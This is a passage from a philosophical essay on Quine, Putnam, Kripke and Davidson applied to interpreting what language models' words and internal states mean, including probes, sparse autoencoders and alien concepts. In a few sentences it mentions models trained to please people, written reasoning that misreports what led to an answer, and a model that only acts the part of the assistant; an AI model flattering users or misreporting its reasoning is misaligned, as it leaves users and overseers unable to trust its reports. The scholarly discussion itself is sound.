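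The linguist and her rival agree about when "Gavagai" is true but disagree about what its words refer to. Quine calls this problem the inscrutability of reference. His indeterminacy of translation is a stronger thesis about whole sentences. It holds that two complete translation manuals could fit all of a speaker's dispositions to speak and still translate one of his sentences into English sentences that are not even roughly equivalent. One translation might be true and the other false.

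Quine expects this to happen with sentences that are far from observation, such as "Neutrinos lack mass", which physicists believed at the time. Suppose two theories of physics make all the same predictions. Both linguists accept the first theory, and both have matched the speaker's observation sentences with their own. One linguist can interpret the speaker's theoretical sentences as stating the first theory, and the other as stating the second, without any observation counting against either interpretation. Quine concedes that he has no actual pair of rival manuals, because producing one would mean translating an entire language twice from scratch. The case for indeterminacy of sentences is therefore more abstract than the case for inscrutability, and easier to doubt.

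Quine still allows that behaviour determines stimulus meanings and identifies some logical words. An expression is a negation if adding it turns every short sentence the speaker accepts into one they reject, and vice versa. His criterion for "and" closely matches the inferences that define the word on a conceptual-role theory. A researcher could apply both criteria to a model's answers.

### A cat, a dog and a mat

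The trouble with counting arises because one rabbit has many parts. A different kind of reinterpretation avoids it by exchanging every object for exactly one other. Imagine a world that contains only a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex and a mat. Felix is on the mat, and Rex is beside it. Let π be this mapping:

π(Felix) = Rex

π(Rex) = the mat

π(the mat) = Felix

Now change the reference of every expression to match.

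| Expression | Usual reference or extension | After the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | Felix |
| "is a cat" | {Felix} | {Rex} |
| "is a dog" | {Rex} | {the mat} |
| "is on" | {(Felix, the mat)} | {(Rex, Felix)} |

On the usual scheme, "Felix is on the mat" is true because the pair (Felix, the mat) belongs to the extension of "is on". After the permutation, "Felix" refers to Rex and "the mat" refers to Felix, so the sentence is true if the pair (Rex, Felix) belongs to the new extension. It does. "Rex is on the mat" is false on both schemes, because neither (Rex, the mat) nor (the mat, Felix) belongs to the relevant extension. In general, for any relation R,

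(a, b) ∈ R if and only if (π(a), π(b)) ∈ π(R)

where π(R) is the set of pairs that results from applying π to both members of every pair in R. The names and the predicates change together, so the changes cancel out. They also cancel out in longer sentences with "not", "and" or "every". Counting and adjectives cause no difficulty either, because the new extension of "cat" has exactly as many members as the old one, and every white cat corresponds to one member of the new extension of "white cat".

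The permuted scheme still works when Felix gets up, even though Rex was never on top of Felix. After the permutation, "is on" applies to x and y when the object that π sends to x is on top of the object that π sends to y. Rex bears this relation to Felix only while Felix is on the mat, so the sentence is true at the same times on both schemes. Pointing does not distinguish the schemes either. If someone points at Felix and says "That is Felix", the permutation makes both "that" and "Felix" refer to Rex, and the sentence is still true.

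Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, describes reinterpretation by such mappings as Quine's favourite argument for inscrutability. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a philosophy course handout, gives an example that maps each object to the whole world minus that object. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to the world minus any tall thing. If Harry is tall, "Harry is tall" is still true.

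### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, uses a similar construction to argue against the view that even an ideal theory of the world might be false. Suppose that the theory is consistent, predicts every observation correctly and is as simple and elegant as anyone could wish. Suppose also that it requires infinitely many objects and that the world contains infinitely many. A theorem of logic then guarantees that the theory has a model in the logician's sense, which is a collection of objects together with an assignment of references that makes every sentence of the theory true.

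The theorem also guarantees a model with exactly as many objects as the world. Putnam pairs the objects in this model one to one with the things in the world, and lets each word refer to the things paired with whatever it refers to in the model. Every sentence of the theory is then true of the world. The permutation of Felix and Rex did not change which sentences were true, but Putnam's construction makes the ideal theory true even if it would have been false on its usual interpretation. He concludes that it makes no sense to call the theory false unless something singles out the usual interpretation as the intended one.

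An externalist will say that causes determine what a word refers to. "Felix" refers to the cat Felix because the chain of uses leads back to that cat and not to a dog. Putnam replies that "causes" is itself a word, and that what it refers to is as puzzling as what "cat" refers to.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) answers that Putnam has confused a condition with a description of it. If reference requires a causal connection, then an interpretation has to respect the connection itself. It is not enough for the sentence "Felix caused our use of his name" to come out true on some interpretation. This is a good reply, since the stomach digests food without depending on the words a biologist must use to explain digestion. However, the reply does not establish that causal connections are the right condition, and Lewis himself preferred another.

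Lewis proposes that some things are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural. Most collections are miscellaneous, such as the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but the members of some, such as all the particles with a certain charge, resemble each other objectively. Lewis holds that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making a speaker's theory true and assigning natural referents. Naturalness comes in degrees, and a category is less natural the longer its definition in terms of basic physics would be. Even an ordinary category such as cats would have a very long definition. But in a world with billions of objects, the definition of the permuted relation for "is on" would also have to include the whole mapping, so Lewis's account favours the usual interpretation.

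Naturalness does much less to settle what "gavagai" means. Lewis wrote in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory as favouring rabbits over undetached parts. He thought a sensible realist could accept some indeterminacy. Bas van Fraassen argues that philosophers need no theory of naturalness here, because the paradox disappears once they take account of speakers and how they use their language.

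If Lewis is right, naturalness depends on the things a word might refer to, not on who uses the word. If naturalness determines that a person's "cat" refers to cats, it could do the same for a model's "cat", as long as the model's word meets the other conditions for referring.

### Plus and quus

A permutation leaves every sentence with the same truth value, so the rival interpretations never recommend different answers. In a puzzle that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, the rivals agree about everything a speaker has said so far and disagree about what she should say next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

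x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier sums fit both functions. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past use is 5.

The sceptic lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, and asks which of them makes 125 the right answer. If she says that she learned a rule, such as counting two heaps of stones together, he can reply that she learned it through words and examples, and that "count" is open to the same kind of reinterpretation as "plus". If she says that she was always disposed to answer 125, he can choose a version of quus that departs from addition only at numbers too long for her to have any disposition to add. Besides, people are sometimes disposed to make mistakes, so what she would say need not be the right answer.

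Quine counts only behaviour as evidence, so a critic who thinks there is more to the mind than behaviour can reject his starting point. This objection does not work against Kripke's sceptic, who also allows appeals to mental facts.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models, with training examples in place of past sums. They gave models addition problems with longer numbers than any in the models' addition training. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to the trained length and collapsed beyond it. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of correct answers, but none removed the collapse.

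The result is good evidence that those models had not learned addition. It does not confirm the sceptic's claim, which would apply equally to a model that got every sum right. Testing a model on longer sums can reveal that it has learned a particular quus-like function, but no finite set of sums can rule out every such function, for a model or a person.

Kripke's own solution appeals to a community, whose members accept some answers and correct others. Barman and colleagues argue that a model under test differs from a human speaker because it is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments, while other people continually hold a speaker to a rule. The contrast is weaker for a model in everyday use, because users reject its mistakes and developers can train the next version on users' corrections.

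### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the problem Quine described is not special to language. Any body of data fits more than one theory, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables or trees. On this view, a linguist choosing between two translations is in the same position as any other scientist choosing between two theories.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine replies that both translation manuals would still fit all the physical facts even if scientists settled on one of the theories of nature that the data allow. That theory would fix those facts, including the movement of every molecule in the speaker's body. Quine adds the physicalist premise that there are no facts beyond those the physical facts determine, and concludes that there is no fact about which manual is right.

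The disagreement is about whether both manuals fit all the physical facts. Quine's examples show that they fit the speaker's behaviour. The physical facts also include the speaker's history, such as which animals were present when he learned the word, and the processes in his brain. An externalist can say that some of these facts favour one translation, but then has to explain why those facts determine reference and others do not. John Searle and others object to the conclusion itself, because it implies that a speaker's own word "rabbit" has no definite reference even for her. That implication is hard to believe, but pointing it out doesn't identify a mistake in the argument.

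Chomsky's description does fit some examples that writers on AI connect with Quine. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) discusses a computer vision system for which "wolf" refers to snow, and attributes this to the inscrutability of reference. A system can learn to apply "wolf" to snow if the wolves in its training photographs usually stand in snow. Testing it on a photograph of a wolf on grass would reveal the problem, but no photograph can distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts. The agent that judges files by date is like the vision system, because its treatment of the lease reveals that its "old" differs from the user's.

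### Inspecting a model's weights

Quine thinks it would be inappropriate to look "deep into the subject's head" for the meaning of a word, even if someone could. His first reason is that language is a public skill, which people teach each other by responding to what they can all observe. His second is that speakers of one language may have very different connections in their brains. Researchers cannot record everything that happens in a speaker's brain, but they can record every number inside a language model whose weights they have. Quine's argument gives them reason to doubt that they could discover from those numbers what the model's words refer to.

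Quine's other reason is that two people who speak both the unknown language and English could behave exactly alike when speaking either language on its own, and differ only in how they translate between the two. He grants, for the sake of argument, that each person's nerves contain a correspondence between the sentences of the two languages. A complete brain scan would then show how each of them translates without showing that either is correct. The same could be true of two models that behave alike in English and alike in Swahili but have different internal connections between the languages.

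Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that occurs whenever a model processes a picture of a rabbit or the word "rabbit". Every such picture also shows undetached rabbit parts. Researchers who say that the pattern represents rabbits are translating it, and they face the same problem as Quine's linguist, because the evidence fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts".

Examining an AI system's internals can still answer ordinary questions about meaning. Researchers might find that an agent judges whether a file is old from its date alone, and so predict that it would delete an old lease. They may also reject Quine's restriction on what counts as evidence. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, an internal state represents what training selected it to track, so the weights and the training history together are evidence of what it represents. This evidence probably could not distinguish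 rabbits from rabbit parts, though, because a state that tracked either would have led to the same rewards.

### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, turns a related argument against language models alone. Nissani treats a language as a one-to-one mapping L from a set of concepts K to a set of words W:

L: K → W

A language's grammar and the meanings of its words make some words more likely than others in a given context. People learn the words, their meanings, the grammar and all these probabilities. A model's developers give it the words, and it learns only the probabilities.

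Nissani then imagines two communities with no concepts in common, such as humans and intelligent ants. Their sets of concepts could be the same size and their tables of probabilities could match, however unlikely that is. Because the choice of words is arbitrary, both communities could also use the same words. Learning the human table would then not be enough for a model to determine whether a word stands for a human or an ant concept. Nissani calls this an inherent ambiguity barrier and concludes that models cannot understand what they produce.

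Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English*, the thought experiment supports the claim that word statistics alone do not determine what words refer to. Externalists can give the same reply to both, since the model learned from human text and not from text written by the ants. Photographs from an ant colony would also differ from photographs of human life, so a model that learned from captioned photographs would have more evidence about what the words refer to.

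A more serious weakness is that Nissani assumes people have the mapping from concepts to words. Nissani's evidence is that some human brain cells respond selectively to a particular person or thing, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. But whenever Aniston is in view, so are undetached parts of her, and Quine could ask whether the cell responds to her or to those parts, the same kind of question he asked about "gavagai". If a selective response is enough to give a person a concept, a similar response inside a model needs an explanation too. Nissani asserts that current models have no such set of concepts but does not look inside any model.

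### The same permutation between two people

The permutation of Felix, Rex and the mat works whoever is speaking. Suppose Anna tells Tom that Felix is on the mat. Tom could interpret her as usual, or he could take "Felix" to refer to Rex, "the mat" to refer to Felix, and "is on" to stand for the permuted relation. Either way, he would agree with her on exactly the same occasions. If she asked him to fetch Felix, the permutation would also change the reference of "fetch", and he would still pick up the cat.

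The permutation therefore gives no reason to think that people share meanings with each other but not with models. Anyone who uses it to show that a model's words have no definite reference has to accept the same conclusion about people, or find something that fixes reference for people and that models lack. Candidates include intentions, causal history and perception.

*Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) explains that, for Quine, observation sentences connect with the world because people share standards of perceptual similarity, which evolution has fitted to their environment. Other people also reinforce the use of certain sounds in certain circumstances. Children have this contact with the world before they master reference. A model that receives only text lacks it, and so has no stimulus meaning for "Rabbit". This lack of stimulation is a real difference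 from people, but it is unrelated to permutations. If a model accepts photographs, researchers can compare its answers about which ones show a rabbit with a person's.

*Concept Alignment* (2024) draws on Quine to argue that using a language does not guarantee access to the concepts other speakers have in mind, and that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure. A shared structure would be good evidence that two sides will apply and connect their words in the same way. It would not rule out a permutation of the objects the words refer to, because a permutation preserves the whole structure. Even a method that matched a model's words with people's by comparing similarity structures, without a dictionary, would only pair words with words and would not determine which objects they refer to.

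In practice people choose between rival translations without much trouble. Quine's linguist writes "rabbit" because she assumes the speaker is broadly like her, which is a form of the principle of charity. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that learners can acquire words despite infinitely many candidate meanings if they rank the candidates by plausibility, and calculates how weak the ranking can be. Learners with similar rankings can settle on the same meaning even where the evidence permits others. Researchers can test whether a model generalises from a few examples as people do. The user will lose her lease if the agent follows a rule that goes by date, but she will never lose a file because of a permutation that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

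## Interpreting a model as an unknown speaker

Quine's linguist assumes that the speaker is broadly like her because she could not begin without some such assumption. The American philosopher Donald Davidson made this assumption central to a theory of meaning. In 1973 he introduced the term "radical interpretation" for working out what a speaker means and believes, starting with no knowledge of either. He thought people face the same task with their neighbours, but with better evidence. A user who takes an agent's "old" to mean what she means by it has already interpreted the agent, and Davidson's method gives her a way to check that interpretation.

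### Solving for belief and meaning together

Quine's linguist pairs the speaker's sentences with sentences of her own. Davidson's interpreter instead tries to state the conditions in the world under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, that is, believes to be true, and she can often discover this before she understands them. For example, a tourist who watches two people quarrel in Finnish can tell that one accepts a sentence and the other rejects it.

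The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* works through Quine's example in three steps:

1. At noon on Saturday, a speaker holds "Gavagai" true and a rabbit is visible to him.
2. Speakers of the language hold "Gavagai" true at a time if and only if a rabbit is visible to them at that time.
3. "Gavagai" is true, when a speaker says it at a time, if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time.

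Many observations of single speakers support the generalisation about what speakers accept. To get from what they accept to what is true, the interpreter has to assume that they are usually right about rabbits. This assumption is one half of the principle of charity. Davidson called it correspondence, meaning that the speaker believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the speaker's place. The other half, coherence, is the assumption that the speaker reasons logically. Davidson thought interpretation requires charity, because sentences that formed no consistent pattern could not be interpreted. He concluded that anyone who has a language must be mostly right about their surroundings.

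Getting the truth value of one sentence right is weak evidence that a theory of meaning is correct. A theory could pair the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" ("Snow is white") with "Grass is green" and still get its truth value right, because both are true. Davidson therefore wanted a theory of the whole language, with rules for individual words, that predicts what speakers will say in new situations. *Donald Davidson* (Ludwig, 2011) explains how this excludes the odd pairing. The theory would also predict that "Das ist weiss" ("That is white") is true of green things, but German speakers don't say this when they point at grass.

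The user can interpret her agent's "old" in at least two ways.

| File | Agent's judgment | If "old" means "replaced by something newer" | If "old" means "unchanged for a year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | old | correct | correct |
| Draft | not old | mistaken | correct |
| Lease | old | mistaken | correct |
| Final report | not old | correct | correct |

Charity favours the second meaning because that reading attributes no mistakes to the agent. But later evidence can overturn this choice. If the agent adds that the landlord issued a new lease last month, it more likely has a false belief about the lease than a different meaning for "old". Davidson described holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", belief and meaning, so new evidence about one changes what the interpreter should conclude about the other.

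Davidson accepted that several theories might fit all the evidence equally well. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Ludwig doubts this comparison because rival theories connect the same sentence with different conditions in the world. The natural conclusion is then that the interpreter lacks some of the relevant evidence.

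### Two speakers and a common world

When a rabbit runs past, light reaches the speaker's eyes and nerves carry a signal to his brain. All of these events occur when he accepts "Gavagai", so the sentence could be about the light or the nerves instead of the rabbit. In essays from the 1980s onwards, Davidson argued that it takes two creatures to determine which one the sentence is about. Suppose the speaker and a companion both react to the rabbit, and each also reacts to the other's reaction. Different light reaches each of them, but the rabbit is the common cause of their reactions to it. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation.

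Davidson also thought that a creature that had always lived alone could not be wrong, because its own habits would be the only standard for its responses. If two creatures usually respond alike but then respond differently, one of them may have made a mistake. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026), which applies Davidson's ideas to statistics, says that charity and triangulation keep each person's beliefs from becoming merely subjective.

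Many philosophers find it implausible that someone raised in isolation would be unable to think about rabbits. Triangulation also does not solve Quine's puzzle, because two people who look at the same rabbit are also looking at the same undetached rabbit parts.

In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson argued that an interrogator who sees only typed answers cannot tell whether a computer means anything by them, because she cannot see how the answers connect with things around the computer. A chat about rabbits with a model that has learned only from text is similar, since the user and the model respond to each other but not to any rabbit. A user and an agent working in the same folder can respond to a shared object as well as to each other. Both can open a lease there, and if the agent calls it old, the user can object. This is triangulation on a small scale, and it gives the agent something to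 be wrong about when it says "old", even if its only access to the folder is through text.

### What a model holds true

Davidson assumed that an interpreter could find out which sentences a speaker holds true. This is harder with a model, because its answer may change when the user rewords the question. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a model which consistently gives the same wrong answer has a false belief. If the answer depends on the prompt, the model seems to make different judgments at different times and to have no stable belief. He compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person neither definitely believes something nor definitely lacks the belief.

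An interpreter needs answers that vary with the world, as a speaker's acceptance of "Gavagai" varies with whether rabbits are present. A model's answers may also vary with the wording of the question. The interpreter can ask each question in many wordings and keep only the answers that stay the same, but her theory will then cover only part of what the model says. The model's agreement with a sentence is weak evidence that it holds the sentence true if posttraining has rewarded it for pleasing people. When the model acts as an agent, what it does with a file may be better evidence of what it holds true than whether it says yes.

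Models also play roles. Asked to speak as a medieval physician, a model may assert that an imbalance of humours causes fever. An actor playing the physician would say the same, but he has a life outside the role. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes two hypotheses about what lies behind a model's roles. The first is that pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters and posttraining selects a helpful assistant, whose beliefs and goals people can describe in roughly human terms. The second is that the underlying model has a psychology of its own and only acts the part of the assistant. An interpreter who has talked only to the assistant would find it hard to tell which hypothesis is correct.

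Chalmers gives a different answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He holds that the user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model or the hardware. Davidson's more careful statements also concern one individual over a limited period. If Chalmers is right, contradictory answers in two conversations are like a disagreement between two people, and only contradictions within a conversation count against the speaker's coherence. A user who established yesterday what an agent meant by "old" would also have learned about a different speaker from the one she is instructing today, though probably a very similar one.

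People readily extend charity to models. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that fluent output prompts mindreading, the habit of attributing thoughts and goals to whoever is talking. He cites research by Jacobs and colleagues in which people saw more agency in a model after as few as three exposures to its output. An interpreter of a foreign language needs evidence before she can assign a meaning to any word, but when a model writes English, she can assign her own meanings to all its words at once without noticing.

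Davidson's interpreter also begins by assuming, without evidence, that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true. She then tests her theory of what his words mean against what he does next. If the user assumes that the agent means the same thing by "old" as she does, she will wrongly predict that it keeps the lease. An interpretation that correctly predicted what the agent did with unfamiliar files, in new wordings and after corrections, would be much better supported than one based on the fluency of the agent's report.

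### A new name for a new thing

Interpretationists turn this method into a theory of what minds are. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* to explain how a model could coin a name.

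They begin by defending the opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism. It holds that models transmit existing culture, as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. This view can account for new sentences. For example, a program might replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data and print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because "Plato" is copied from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

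New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him in the training text. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. Nobody can have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist.

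On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to use it for something. If models have intentions, they can meet this requirement as people do. Otherwise the intention has to come from someone else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

| Whose intention | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| People who gave feedback in training | Models without such feedback could probably do the task well enough |
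| Developers | The same model might have been built only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt |
| Readers | A frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and predicts rain would then be using an English word |

These objections depend on the judgment that the name would still refer in the unusual case. A reader who thinks that a name produced from a random prompt refers to nobody can still explain reference by the user's intention. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a related position, that most of a model's output has meaning but its new names do not.

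The first example is also less clear than it looks, because much of the description fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre alone, something other than those facts must make it do so. An intention to refer to him could do this, but the model may never have settled on anyone. Murray Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model playing twenty questions need not choose an object at the start. If the user regenerates its final answer, the model may name a different object that still fits all its earlier replies. The picture avoids this difficulty because both sides can see the named parts.

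Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation that appeals to beliefs by its accuracy, the range of situations it covers and how easily people can derive predictions from it. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model replies that Lu teaches students and reads French. People can predict this reply far more easily by supposing that the model believes what it was told than by calculating from its weights. The method can work even when the model makes something up. If the model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter who supposes that it believes this can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, the supposition would predict nothing and an interpretationist would drop it.

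### Whether interpretationism finds too many minds

A robot vacuum cleaner behaves as if it wanted to find dust, but DeVita objects that this description does not track what is happening inside it, and that interpretationism invites the same mistake about language models. Lederman and Mahowald can reply that an explanation has to be better than the alternatives. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground would. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could fool people for a while, but its stored rules explain its mistakes, which attributing a mind to it would not. Lederman and Mahowald add that the beliefs in question require neither consciousness nor much intelligence, since on many theories spiders and fish have them.

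Ned Block imagined a more difficult case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. Its behaviour would support the same interpretation as an intelligent person's, yet it only looks up answers. Someone who denies that it has beliefs must think that beliefs depend partly on internal processes. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* accordingly examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

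Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes him defining a quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define belief, but as a stipulation rather than a theory of belief. DeVita finds the resulting explanations hollow. He prefers diagrams without psychological terms, in which a query leads through a body of information to an output, with a measure of certainty added for something like belief and a ranking of options for something like desire. But a search engine also connects queries with information and outputs. A user who wants to know whether an agent will delete her lease needs to predict what the agent will do with the information, and "quasi-belief" at least comes with a way to predict that.

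### Reading a model's attitudes from its internals

David Lewis answered Davidson in 1974 with a version of radical interpretation that allows more evidence. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows this much about a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers can come close with an AI system, because they can record its weights and activity and test how it would respond to other inputs.

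Chalmers proposes using this information for propositional interpretability, which means identifying a system's attitudes to whole propositions. Finding that the concepts "lease" and "delete" are active inside an agent would not reveal whether it represents that it should delete the lease or that it should not. Even the complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. His long-term aim is a "thought log", which for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

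Evidence that an internal state has a particular content can come from what the state responds to or from what the system does with it. Meng and colleagues relied on the second kind in 2022. They located activity that led a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then altered the model so that it answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make both connections, so the researchers had changed something narrower than a belief.

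Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activity whether a proposition is true in the situation described to the model. In 2024, Feng and colleagues combined probes that found names, found countries, and matched the names with the countries. Together, the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But to train a probe, researchers need to know which propositions are true and decide in advance what to look for.

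Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. These networks re-encode a model's activity so that only a few of very many units are active at once, and people then try to interpret the units. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model keep talking about the bridge. Just under half the units seemed interpretable, but most of the interpretations were single concepts rather than propositions, and the bridge unit sometimes responded to other bridges. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but Chalmers notes that it can misreport or omit what led to the answer.

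Pierucci and colleagues describe a newer method, natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activity into a description in words and then try to reconstruct the activity from the description. The quality of the reconstruction measures how much information the translation into words preserves. Some information may be lost because the description was poor, or because people have no words for it.

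### Concepts that people lack

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) describes a town where life expectancy falls and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data and traffic logs and finds a factor that links certain patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that needs a name, or it might fit none of the categories that people use. In the second case, the system's output would have alien content, a meaning that people cannot express. This could be true even of an English sentence such as "Lucie is high risk", because the system could be using the words to express something other than their usual meaning.

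Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with alien meanings. People could report the system's words using a nearby meaning of their own, as someone might report "Ouch!" by saying that the speaker is in pain. The report does not mean the same as the cry, but it is close enough for many purposes. Alternatively, people could learn the alien meaning. They could easily define "gloobish" as "whatever the system detects when its red light flashes", but they still wouldn't know what the system detects. To make "gloobish" mean the property itself, they would need to have the right relation to the system's usage, and which relation is right depends on what gives the system's words their meaning.

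What gives a model's words their meaning could be alien too. Causal chains may determine what human names refer to, while something about how an archive extracted and stored web pages may determine what a model's words mean. The proposal needs some limit. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who says that his pet rock is telling him it is snowing, because in rocks the position of quartz crystals determines meaning. They reject this because the crystals' position cannot explain why a sentence would be true in some situations and false in others. That reply works only if alien content has truth conditions. For content without them, they ask why a feature determines meaning at all, then why that explanation holds, and so on without end.

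Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks the hierarchy is unnecessary. A general metasemantics would cover every possible language, and narrower theories would describe how it applies to particular ones, just as a general law of motion applies to planets and pendulums. He also doesn't think AI is needed to show that theories based on people are too narrow. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person who comes into existence by accident. If Swampman can think, thought does not require an evolutionary history.

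Eklund asks how alien a language's content could be. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things observed before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. A language full of such words would be hard to learn, but the words would still be ordinary predicates, so Eklund does not count it as structurally alien. A more alien language might have no names or predicates, or its sentences might describe the world without having truth conditions. A sentence's appearance is a poor guide to its structure. "Mortal senile wise" is not an English sentence, but a community could use it to say that something is mortal, senile and wise. Eklund speculates that if models process language very differently from people, their English-looking sentences might have an unfamiliar structure. He has no clear example of an alien language, but he believes such languages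 are possible because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing.

Pierucci and colleagues look for alien content in a model's internal activity. They call a distinction that a model represents and uses, but for which people have no adequate concept, a xeno-representation. If M is the set of distinctions that the model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can interpret, the xeno-representations are

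X = M \ H

To show how much room there is, they count possible properties, treating any set of internal states as a property. A system with three possible states has 2³ = 8 such sets, and one with N states has 2ᴺ. If the number of states were infinite, Cantor's theorem would make the properties uncountable. Finite descriptions are countable, so some properties would have no description. A real computer has finitely many states, but many of the descriptions would be impossibly long.

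The same calculation applies to the temperature of a cup of tea, even though tea has no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these sets mean nothing to a model, and that whether X contains anything is an empirical question. They propose looking for a pattern of activity that recurs reliably and has specific effects when altered, but is still hard to describe. Their hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact. They also observe that most existing methods start from human labels, which helps explain why researchers mostly find familiar concepts.

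People might fail to describe such a feature because they haven't tried hard enough or been ingenious enough. If they learned to predict its responses from examples and gave it a name, they would have acquired the concept. The programme could therefore find concepts that people lack now more easily than it could show that there is a concept they cannot acquire.

### Davidson against untranslatable languages

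In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argued that no language could be wholly untranslatable. Philosophers had described conceptual schemes as different ways of organising the world or of fitting experience. Organising a wardrobe means arranging the clothes in it, and if two languages organise the same things, an interpreter can start by translating the words for those things. Davidson thought that fitting all possible experience amounts to being true, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language whose sentences were largely true but impossible to translate. He objected that people understand what truth is for another language through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", which depend on translation. Without any translation, an observer has no reason to regard the noises or marks as a language.

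Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be more in the world than people can conceive. He imagined a community whose members never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to deny that such concepts exist would be wrong. The example shows that there can be concepts a community is unable to grasp, but it does not describe a wholly alien language, because adults and nine-year-olds share many concepts.

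Cappelen and Dever raise two further objections. People might recognise that an alien system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of their own categories matched its groups. The system might also have no beliefs or desires, in which case the principle of charity would not apply. Davidson could accept that the system had no beliefs or desires and deny that it had a language. The disagreement would then be about whether something without beliefs can mean anything, which also divides Hattiangadi and Schoubye from their critics.

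Davidson left room for smaller differences. If a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use "yawl" for boats that others call ketches. An interpreter can tell which only because she and her friend agree about boats, masts and much else, and sometimes the evidence will not settle whether they differ in belief or in meaning. A model could likewise share most human concepts but have some that people lack, or treat two words as synonyms when no person would. Training on human text makes this mixture more likely than a wholly alien language. The user can discover that her agent means something different by "old" because they agree about which file is the lease, when someone last changed it and whether it is still in force.

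## Tests of single words: people against people, models against people

Experiments on ordinary nouns suggest that two people might also have disagreed about the file in the folder, as the user and her agent did. Speakers of a language mostly agree about which animals are penguins, but they differ a good deal in how they relate penguins to other animals and in what they think penguins are like. Anyone testing whether a model means what people mean by a word therefore needs to know how much people differ from one another.

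### How much people differ

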